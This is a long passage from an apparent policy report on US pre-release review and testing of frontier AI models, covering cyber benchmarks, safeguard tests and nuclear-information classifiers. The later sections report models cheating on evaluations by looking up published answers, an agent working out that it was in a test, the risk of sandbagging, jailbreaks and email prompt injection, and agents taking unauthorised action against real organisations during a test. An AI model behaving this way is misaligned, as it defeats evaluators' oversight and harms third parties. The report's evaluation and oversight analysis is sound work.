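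Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. During the government's review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible so that the tests would cover roughly what customers would get. But a company that submits a model later has less time to fix any flaws.

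The definition is vague, and "state-of-the-art" is an odd basis for a security rule because it compares a model with its rivals, while the danger to a hospital's network, for example, depends on what the model can do. A model surpassed next month may no longer count as state of the art, but it will be just as able to break into that network. The NSA's classified threshold might solve this by setting a fixed level of ability, but the government has not publicly explained how the threshold relates to the definition.

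Companies also seem unsure which models qualify. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, said that developers and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently, though the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very likely qualify. A month later, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September that the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be enough for three large developers in regular contact with officials, but it is much less help to a smaller company. Semafor reported industry fears that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the process.

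### Why open-weight models are outside it

The framework excludes American open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reported.

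There are reasonable arguments for excluding open-weight models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release increasingly capable ones without submitting them to the NSA, so a review that slowed only their American competitors would push users towards the Chinese models. Also, if open models trail the best closed ones, the government will already have seen similar abilities in a closed model it tested months earlier.

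But testing before release matters most for open-weight models. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add filters, restrict who uses it or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't get them back, and users can train away its refusals. Open models can be dangerous even if they trail closed ones slightly, because a model six months behind the frontier may still be able to attack a poorly defended water company. Excluding them from review makes more sense as industrial policy than as security policy. The exclusion may not be permanent, since Xinhua reported that an open model might face review later if its abilities made a breakthrough.

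### GPT-5.6 and Astra

The government was influencing releases before the framework was ready. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and made clear that it would have preferred a general release.

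CAISI ran further tests on GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The order of events differed from the one in section 3, since officials were still testing the model after partners had received it.

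OpenAI's next major model, Astra, is the clearest known case since the framework was finished. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level on the company's own scale. It confirmed this on 1 September. Sam Altman told Axios that the administration had reviewed the model before release and that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

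OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, initially only to businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Neither OpenAI nor the government has announced when the review began or whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model. OpenAI reached its preliminary finding on the night of 6 August, 28 days before the release. If the government waited for that finding before starting its review, it had less than the full 30 days.

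### Can a company refuse the label?

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, objected to the order on the day Trump signed it. In a post that Breaking Defense quoted, he argued that a company can choose whether to hand over a model but can't refuse the NSA's decision that the model is covered, which is based on a classified benchmark the company can neither see nor contest.

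The order's text supports Koopman, since Section 3(a) doesn't require a developer's consent and the order offers no appeal. But the NSA would struggle to judge an unreleased model without the company's help. It could test a released model through the ordinary paid service, but that would be too late for a review before release. So the risk of an unwanted label falls mostly on companies that have already approached the government or put their model on sale.

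The label carries no legal duties under the order, but its indirect effects may be more important. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, those that stay out may face informal pressure and damage to their reputations. A hospital might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA had designated but never examined in detail. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models now implicitly threaten any company that turns down a government request. This is plausible, and Altman's "of course" is consistent with it, but OpenAI also had its own good reasons to want a second opinion on a model with critical hacking ability.

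### Should the threshold be secret?

Keeping the threshold classified has advantages. If the NSA published its test, developers could train a model to do well or badly on those tasks, and the score would be a poor measure of its general ability. Publication could also expose the agency's own hacking techniques or unpatched flaws, since the tasks may draw on them. An enemy could use even the passing mark to estimate how strong an attack American officials think their networks can survive.

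The burden falls mainly on developers, who may not know in advance whether a model will be covered and so cannot plan a launch with confidence. Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria also do not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. The governments of foreign developers may not want them to submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

These arguments for secrecy apply much more strongly to the test questions than to a general description of the threshold. OpenAI publishes such a description for its "critical" level, and an attacker learns almost nothing from it. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

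The NSA could publish something similar and keep its tasks and passing mark classified. Companies would still have to use their judgement, since "many" systems is imprecise and OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra was over its threshold. But a developer without contacts in Washington would at least have some idea of when to ask for a test.

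## Testing a model's ability to hack

The NSA keeps its hacking benchmark secret, but CAISI and UK AISI publish results from theirs in enough detail to show how a government cyber test works. Testers put the model in control of a computer, give it a target and a budget, and record how far it gets. The score depends on the target, the budget and the number of attempts as well as on the model, so an official can learn little from the score alone.

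### Puzzles, real software and practice networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. A tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed program or website, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. Marking is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that usually require ten years of experience in computer security. CAISI uses 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University.

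Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to compare, but each one tests a skill in isolation, and the setup reveals that there is a flaw to find. Tests on real software are closer to an attacker's work. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for each of 16 milestones. The early ones include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

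ExploitBench measures how well a model can use a flaw that somebody else has found. Finding new flaws is harder to score, because nobody knows how many a program contains. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that the partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Testers can't turn that count into a success rate without knowing how many vulnerabilities the model missed.

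The most realistic public tests use practice networks, or cyber ranges. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

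Because the steps come in order, a model that gets stuck at step 11 is never tested on step 12. UK AISI also warns that a stall is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the hacking skill for that step or may have lost track of a long plan.

### Tools, budgets and filters

A language model on its own only writes text. To let it hack, testers connect it to an agent scaffold, a program that repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and shows it the results. CAISI uses a standard scaffold from Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Criminals and spies can build better ones, so a plain scaffold tends to make a model look weaker than it is.

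The budget is usually a number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens for an attempt at an easier puzzle, 50 million for a hard one and 100 million for a practice network. CAISI counts differently. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the budget for a puzzle is one million weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

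Total input is large because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens, reads 1 million distinct tokens, and processes 18.5 million in total, counting rereading. These count as 400,000, 230,000 and 370,000 weighted tokens respectively, which add up to the full budget of 1 million.

Testers who set the token limit too low will underrate the model. Mythos Preview was still making progress when UK AISI stopped it at 100 million tokens. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that raising such limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so a foreign intelligence service could pay for thousands. A threshold for dangerous hacking ability therefore means little unless officials also set the token limit for the test.

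Testers must also decide which safeguards to switch off. CAISI tested the American models Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters around the public versions but with the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so the scores may slightly understate what a thief could do with a stolen copy. For the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, which kept its questions from the developers. It then repeated some of the developers' published tests to check that it had installed the models properly.

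### Measuring models against people and each other

A score of 60% on a set of puzzles is hard for a minister to interpret, so UK AISI also reports results as the time human experts would need for the same tasks. Its staff timed experts on over a third of the short tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. They then calculated the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, which they call its time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

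In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but it is unclear by how much because the test was too easy for them. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that UK AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

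CAISI compares models with each other, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model gets little credit for solving tasks that every other model also solves, and models that took somewhat different tests can still be compared on one scale. CAISI converts ability into points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260 across five subjects, including hacking. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

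### Results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

UK AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles. A year earlier, no model had completed one. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over the whole network in "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It failed on "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the office part of the network and had little chance to attack the industrial equipment.

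Anthropic later gave UK AISI a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported UK AISI's view that the gains were therefore not limited to one family of models. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed "The Last Ones", the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

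The second version of Mythos Preview shows a problem with testing a model only once before release. It kept the same product name, but a certificate based on the first version would have wrongly listed it as unable to finish "Cooling Tower".

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about American ones, probably in part because it can test open-weight models without an agreement and has no trade secrets to protect. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI found that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. That November, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, though it still trailed the leading American models.

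CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good argument for independent testing. Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models two months old. CAISI put the gap at eight months. It had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and some had never been public, so DeepSeek could not have trained the model on the answers to those. On the 285 hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated the model's score at 32% from a partial run, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

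CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which measure how much a score might vary by chance.

| Model | Capture-the-flag puzzles | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 40.7% ± 1.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 57.2% ± 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% ± 3.0 | 38.1% ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% ± 2.9 | 21.4% ± 0.9 |

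GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the puzzles by a margin small enough to be luck, but Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is far too large to be explained that way. If the NSA set a threshold using puzzles alone, it might treat the two models alike and miss a big difference in their ability to build exploits.

Even the ExploitBench numbers are less exact than they look. All 41 flaws come from one program, so the small errors don't show how a model would do against other software, such as a bank's payment system. CAISI published a figure of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, but two weeks later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave 24%. That change is bigger than the stated error would suggest, perhaps because the set-up differed.

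The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, and published their findings a week after its release, before its weights were due to become public. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. It took over "The Last Ones" once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

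Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. In tests by Irregular, a private security research company, it completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the previous model completed none of the company's long scenarios.

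Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking range from four to seven months. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on practice networks, though it treats the second estimate as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.3 using an index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, but that estimate also covers mathematics and science. UK AISI put the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks. By any of these estimates, a hospital has well under a year between the first closed model with a new hacking ability and a model with the same ability that anyone can download.

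### Three successes in ten attempts

A model may succeed at an attack on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the attack and count the successes. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. If a model succeeds in 3 of them, the best guess is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. True rates within that range are reasonably compatible with the result. At a true rate of 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and at 65% it would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

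The same calculation gives these intervals for "The Last Ones":

| Model | Full takeovers in 10 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |

Most of these ranges overlap heavily. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, because if both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, a gap of three or more would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The new version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it had improved. The average number of steps also helps, because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones.

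Suppose officials test Heron, the invented model from the calendar in the previous section, and a model counts as covered if it can take over the practice network at least half the time. Heron succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate may be as low as 7% or as high as 65%. An official who wants strong evidence before applying the label would not apply it to Heron, but a more cautious official would. The government therefore has to decide in advance whether to label a model when its results are inconclusive. Requiring 5 successes in 10 wouldn't avoid the problem, because a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would fall short 38% of the time.

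Running about 80 attempts would narrow the margin of error to roughly ten percentage points either way. If each attempt takes a day and the testers can run five at once, they need 16 days, more than half of the 30 that Executive Order 14409 allows. At the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the computing would cost only about $6,800, so time is a tighter limit than money. If Larkfield replaces Heron with an improved version on day 12, the testers have to start again.

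Testers don't need 80 attempts for every model. A model that succeeds 9 times in 10 is very probably above the 50% mark, and one that never succeeds is very probably below it. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that stops a test once the estimate is good enough. The days this saves might be better spent testing the model on a different network, because even 80 attempts on one network reveal little about how it would perform on others.

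Even a low success rate can be a security concern if a model can attack repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Ten attempts give a 97% chance if p is 30%, and about an even chance if p is 7%, the bottom of the interval. But a real victim may notice the first failed attack and block the next nine, so the formula gives something close to the worst case.

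"At least once" results, such as Irregular's 3 of 13, need careful reading because a tester can raise the score by making more attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

### Testing the safeguards

CAISI tests safeguards separately, on the versions of models that customers use. For GLM-5.2, it wrote 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a refusal. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without stating a malicious purpose, the model never refused. Its refusals seemed to depend more on the user's stated purpose than on the task.

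It's not obvious that a model should refuse to build exploits, since defenders also build them to show that a flaw is serious. That is why CAISI made the purpose of its 30 requests explicit. A company that runs a closed service can avoid this problem by checking who its customers are, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking the practice network either. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison calls for some caution, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with these findings.

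CAISI also tests whether an outsider can hijack a model working for someone else, for example by planting instructions in an email that the model will read. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but attacks that CAISI designed specifically for it succeeded sooner than attacks on the American models.

OpenAI and Anthropic repaired their defences after working with the two institutes in 2025, but those defences may still be vulnerable. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, against the best-defended systems.

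### Undefended networks, cheating and escapes

UK AISI's practice networks have nobody watching for intruders and no security software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that at least one route to the end exists. Success therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly protected network once it is inside. Many hospitals and town councils probably have networks somewhat like this. UK AISI said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network, and it is building practice networks with active monitoring to find out.

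Models also cheat on these tests. CAISI examined the records of earlier tests on 40 puzzles and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a published solution online three times, and its o3 model once. An official who saw only the scores would have counted these as successful hacks. By July 2026 UK AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can cut off internet access and write new puzzles, but they still have to read the records, which can be very long. UK AISI has built software to help testers read them.

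A model may also work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and officials would then clear a dangerous system. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Tests could also overstate the danger, because a model that believes nothing is real may attack more recklessly than it would outside the sandbox.

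In the worst known failure of a government hacking test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI discovered this during a routine evaluation and later investigated why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

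UK AISI itself disclosed the incident and announced tighter security on 1 October, while acknowledging that it had more to do. NIST has since published key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. However, a model without internet access can't download the tools that a real attacker would use, so a more isolated test is safer but may underestimate the model's ability to hack.

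### Did Mythos break into the NSA's classified systems?

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him about a test of Mythos. According to Warner, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed this.

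Some headlines attributed the words to Rudd, but the public has them only from Warner, who was making a political argument at the time. According to a longer version of the remark on the website Virtual Uncle, Warner was thankful that the developer was Anthropic and warned against relying on voluntary testing alone when a less ethical chief executive might be in charge. That argument gave Warner a reason to choose the most striking description, though the account may still be accurate.

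A US official gave a milder version two weeks later. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities during a red-team exercise and that no outsider had breached the systems. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) included a similar report alongside the alarming quotation. Finding a vulnerability can mean noticing that a server lacks an update, while breaking in means using the flaw to reach something protected. A model might find vulnerabilities in nearly every system but break into very few.

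This difference explains much of the disagreement over the test. People who took Warner literally concluded that a commercial model could defeat some of the best-protected networks in the world. Sceptics saw a second-hand description of an authorised exercise in which the testers may have given the model a lot of help. Neither side could check its interpretation, because the government has published none of the details that UK AISI gives for its practice networks.

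The most important missing detail is where Mythos started. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so somebody presumably had to bring the model inside or give it a connection. If it started from an employee's account, the result is weak evidence about an attack from abroad, though it would still be worrying evidence of what a spy on the staff could do. The public also doesn't know which systems "almost all" refers to or how many there were, whether people guided the model, whether defenders were trying to stop it, or which version of Mythos the NSA used.

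UK AISI's results make the milder account easy to believe. If Mythos Preview could sometimes take over an undefended network of 20 computers by itself, it could probably find flaws in many government systems when experts pointed it at them. The stronger account goes well beyond the public test results, but it might still be true because the NSA tested real systems and may have used a larger budget and better tools. Officials could settle part of the argument by publishing the starting access, the number of systems and the number of full break-ins, without naming any system or flaw.

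## Testing for knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

A hacking test has a clear result, because the model either takes over the practice network or doesn't. But testers can't build a bomb to check a model's design, so they need an expert to judge whether it would work. Most nuclear weapons experts must keep what they know secret. An expert who tells a company that an answer is dangerous confirms that the model was on the right track. Explaining which sentence is dangerous and why would also reveal weapon design information to engineers who have no clearance.

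The US rules on nuclear secrets, set out in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), forbid anyone with access to the secrets from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, because a comment can do further damage. Although a chatbot's answer is not quite literature, marking it right or wrong would give away the same information.

### Information that is secret from the start

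Most government information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, is secret from the moment it is created. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret". The category covers "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium and on using them to generate energy, except for what the government has since released. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so it can apply even to a student's homework. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976, and that the government classified his work.

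In practice the category is narrower than the definition suggests. Officials presume that basic physics and chemistry, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most civilian power reactor technology are unclassified. They presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of the critical steps in making nuclear material are secret. A model can therefore teach a course in nuclear physics without legal difficulty, but the difficulty begins when it turns general knowledge into a specific design.

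The best-known test of the law came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time, and a judge temporarily blocked the article. A language model also combines public material, and Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would treat its bomb instructions as Restricted Data. The case only weakly supports that prediction, because the injunction was preliminary and the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

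Communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if a person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own published warnings about weapons risks could count against them under this test. They also suggest that if anyone can extract nuclear secrets from an open model's published weights, the weights might be Restricted Data, whereas for a closed model with working filters, only the outputs might be secret.

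The regulation leaves unclear whether a model's answer is classified as soon as it is produced. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that a private company produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give details. A company could argue that an answer is not Restricted Data until one of the two officials signs. The government could reply that the regulation presumes new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data to be classified until an official has reviewed it.

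A company can have problems well before anyone goes to court. Suppose staff at Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier examples, ask their model Heron for a weapon design and get what looks like a good one. They now have a document that may be classified, on computers not approved to hold it, and nobody in the office has the clearance to judge it. This is a strong reason to let the government run the test.

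### From secret tests to a filter

In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such a setting before. The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. In a secure environment, government experts can ask classified questions and discuss the answers freely. Anthropic's public account omits what the tests revealed about the models' knowledge.

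Engineers can do little with test findings that are too highly classified for them to read. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company and the NNSA dealt with this problem. After about a year of testing, the NNSA compiled a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team read it. A hypothetical indicator might be that a user asks how to hide material from inspectors, which an engineer can act on without knowing any weapons physics.

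The idea is older than AI. A government booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, helps readers notice nuclear secrets in documents not marked as secret. But indicators don't include the reasons a subject is worrying, and engineers who don't know those reasons will struggle to extend the list to related subjects that the NNSA missed, or that it left out because naming them would reveal too much.

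Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign. They tested it on artificial prompts because the NNSA could not share secret examples and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA supplied some prompts, and Anthropic generated a larger set from them, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

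Anthropic announced preliminary results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and labelled the other 5.2% benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted. It raised no false alarms on the benign prompts, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Anthropic has not explained whether it kept a separate set of prompts for the final test. If it tuned the classifier on the same prompts, these figures would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

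By then the classifier was already monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East caused false alarms because users were discussing news about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair surprise test, although red-teamers write deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

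Anthropic offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but named no other company that had agreed to adopt it. Five months later, the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) still described uncertainty about which safeguards companies should build in this field. Companies also have trouble sharing findings publicly. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats may be hazardous, partly because of the attention they draw.

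The government plans to do more of this testing. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* asks Congress for money to develop and keep experts who can promptly evaluate what frontier models know about nuclear and radiological weapons. These evaluations would cover proprietary models and also open-source ones, which the classifier on Claude cannot cover. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) also announced a cloud computing system for Restricted Data up to the Secret level, built with Amazon Web Services. The NNSA presented the system as part of its digital modernisation, but it could also make classified tests easier to run.

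### What zero false alarms proves

A result of zero false alarms is only as good as the number of benign prompts in the test. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction r of benign conversations. The chance that it flags none of n independent ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

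If n trials produce no false alarms, one can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Anthropic did not publish the number of benign prompts, but it can be roughly estimated from the other figures. All the classifier's errors were missed harmful prompts. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the set (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful. The remaining 27%, or about 80 of the 300 prompts, were benign.

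With no false alarms in 80 benign prompts, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/80, or 3.75%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign nuclear conversation in 27 would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test, and one that wrongly flagged one in 100 would have about a 45% chance. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate discussions. Eighty prompts are too few to show that, and the false alarms about the Middle East showed that the system did flag them. The calculation also favors the classifier, because it assumes that real conversations resemble the artificial ones.

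### When dangerous requests are rare

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble if hardly anyone makes a dangerous request. The share of alarms that are real is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the detection rate, b is the share of conversations that are dangerous, and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and that 10 of them are dangerous. These numbers are invented, since no company has published real ones. With a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the ten. The false alarms depend on f:

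| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Benign prompts needed to show the rate is this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 3,750 | 1 in 400 | 80 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 30,000 |

The last column is for a classifier that passes every benign prompt. At the highest rate that Anthropic's test allows, reviewers would read about 400 flagged conversations to find one that mattered, and they would probably stop reading carefully long before that. If the company blocked every flagged conversation instead, it would turn away 3,750 students, doctors and journalists to stop nine or ten people.

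A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such an arrangement for the company's wider safeguards. A program that uses little computing power screens every exchange, and a more accurate one that uses more examines only what the first has flagged. The first program can be allowed more false alarms because its flags alone don't lead to a refusal. In the example, if the second check keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, only about 38 false alarms remain and one alarm in five is real. This assumes that the two programs make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both tend to misclassify the same kind of conversation.

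### Chemical and biological tests

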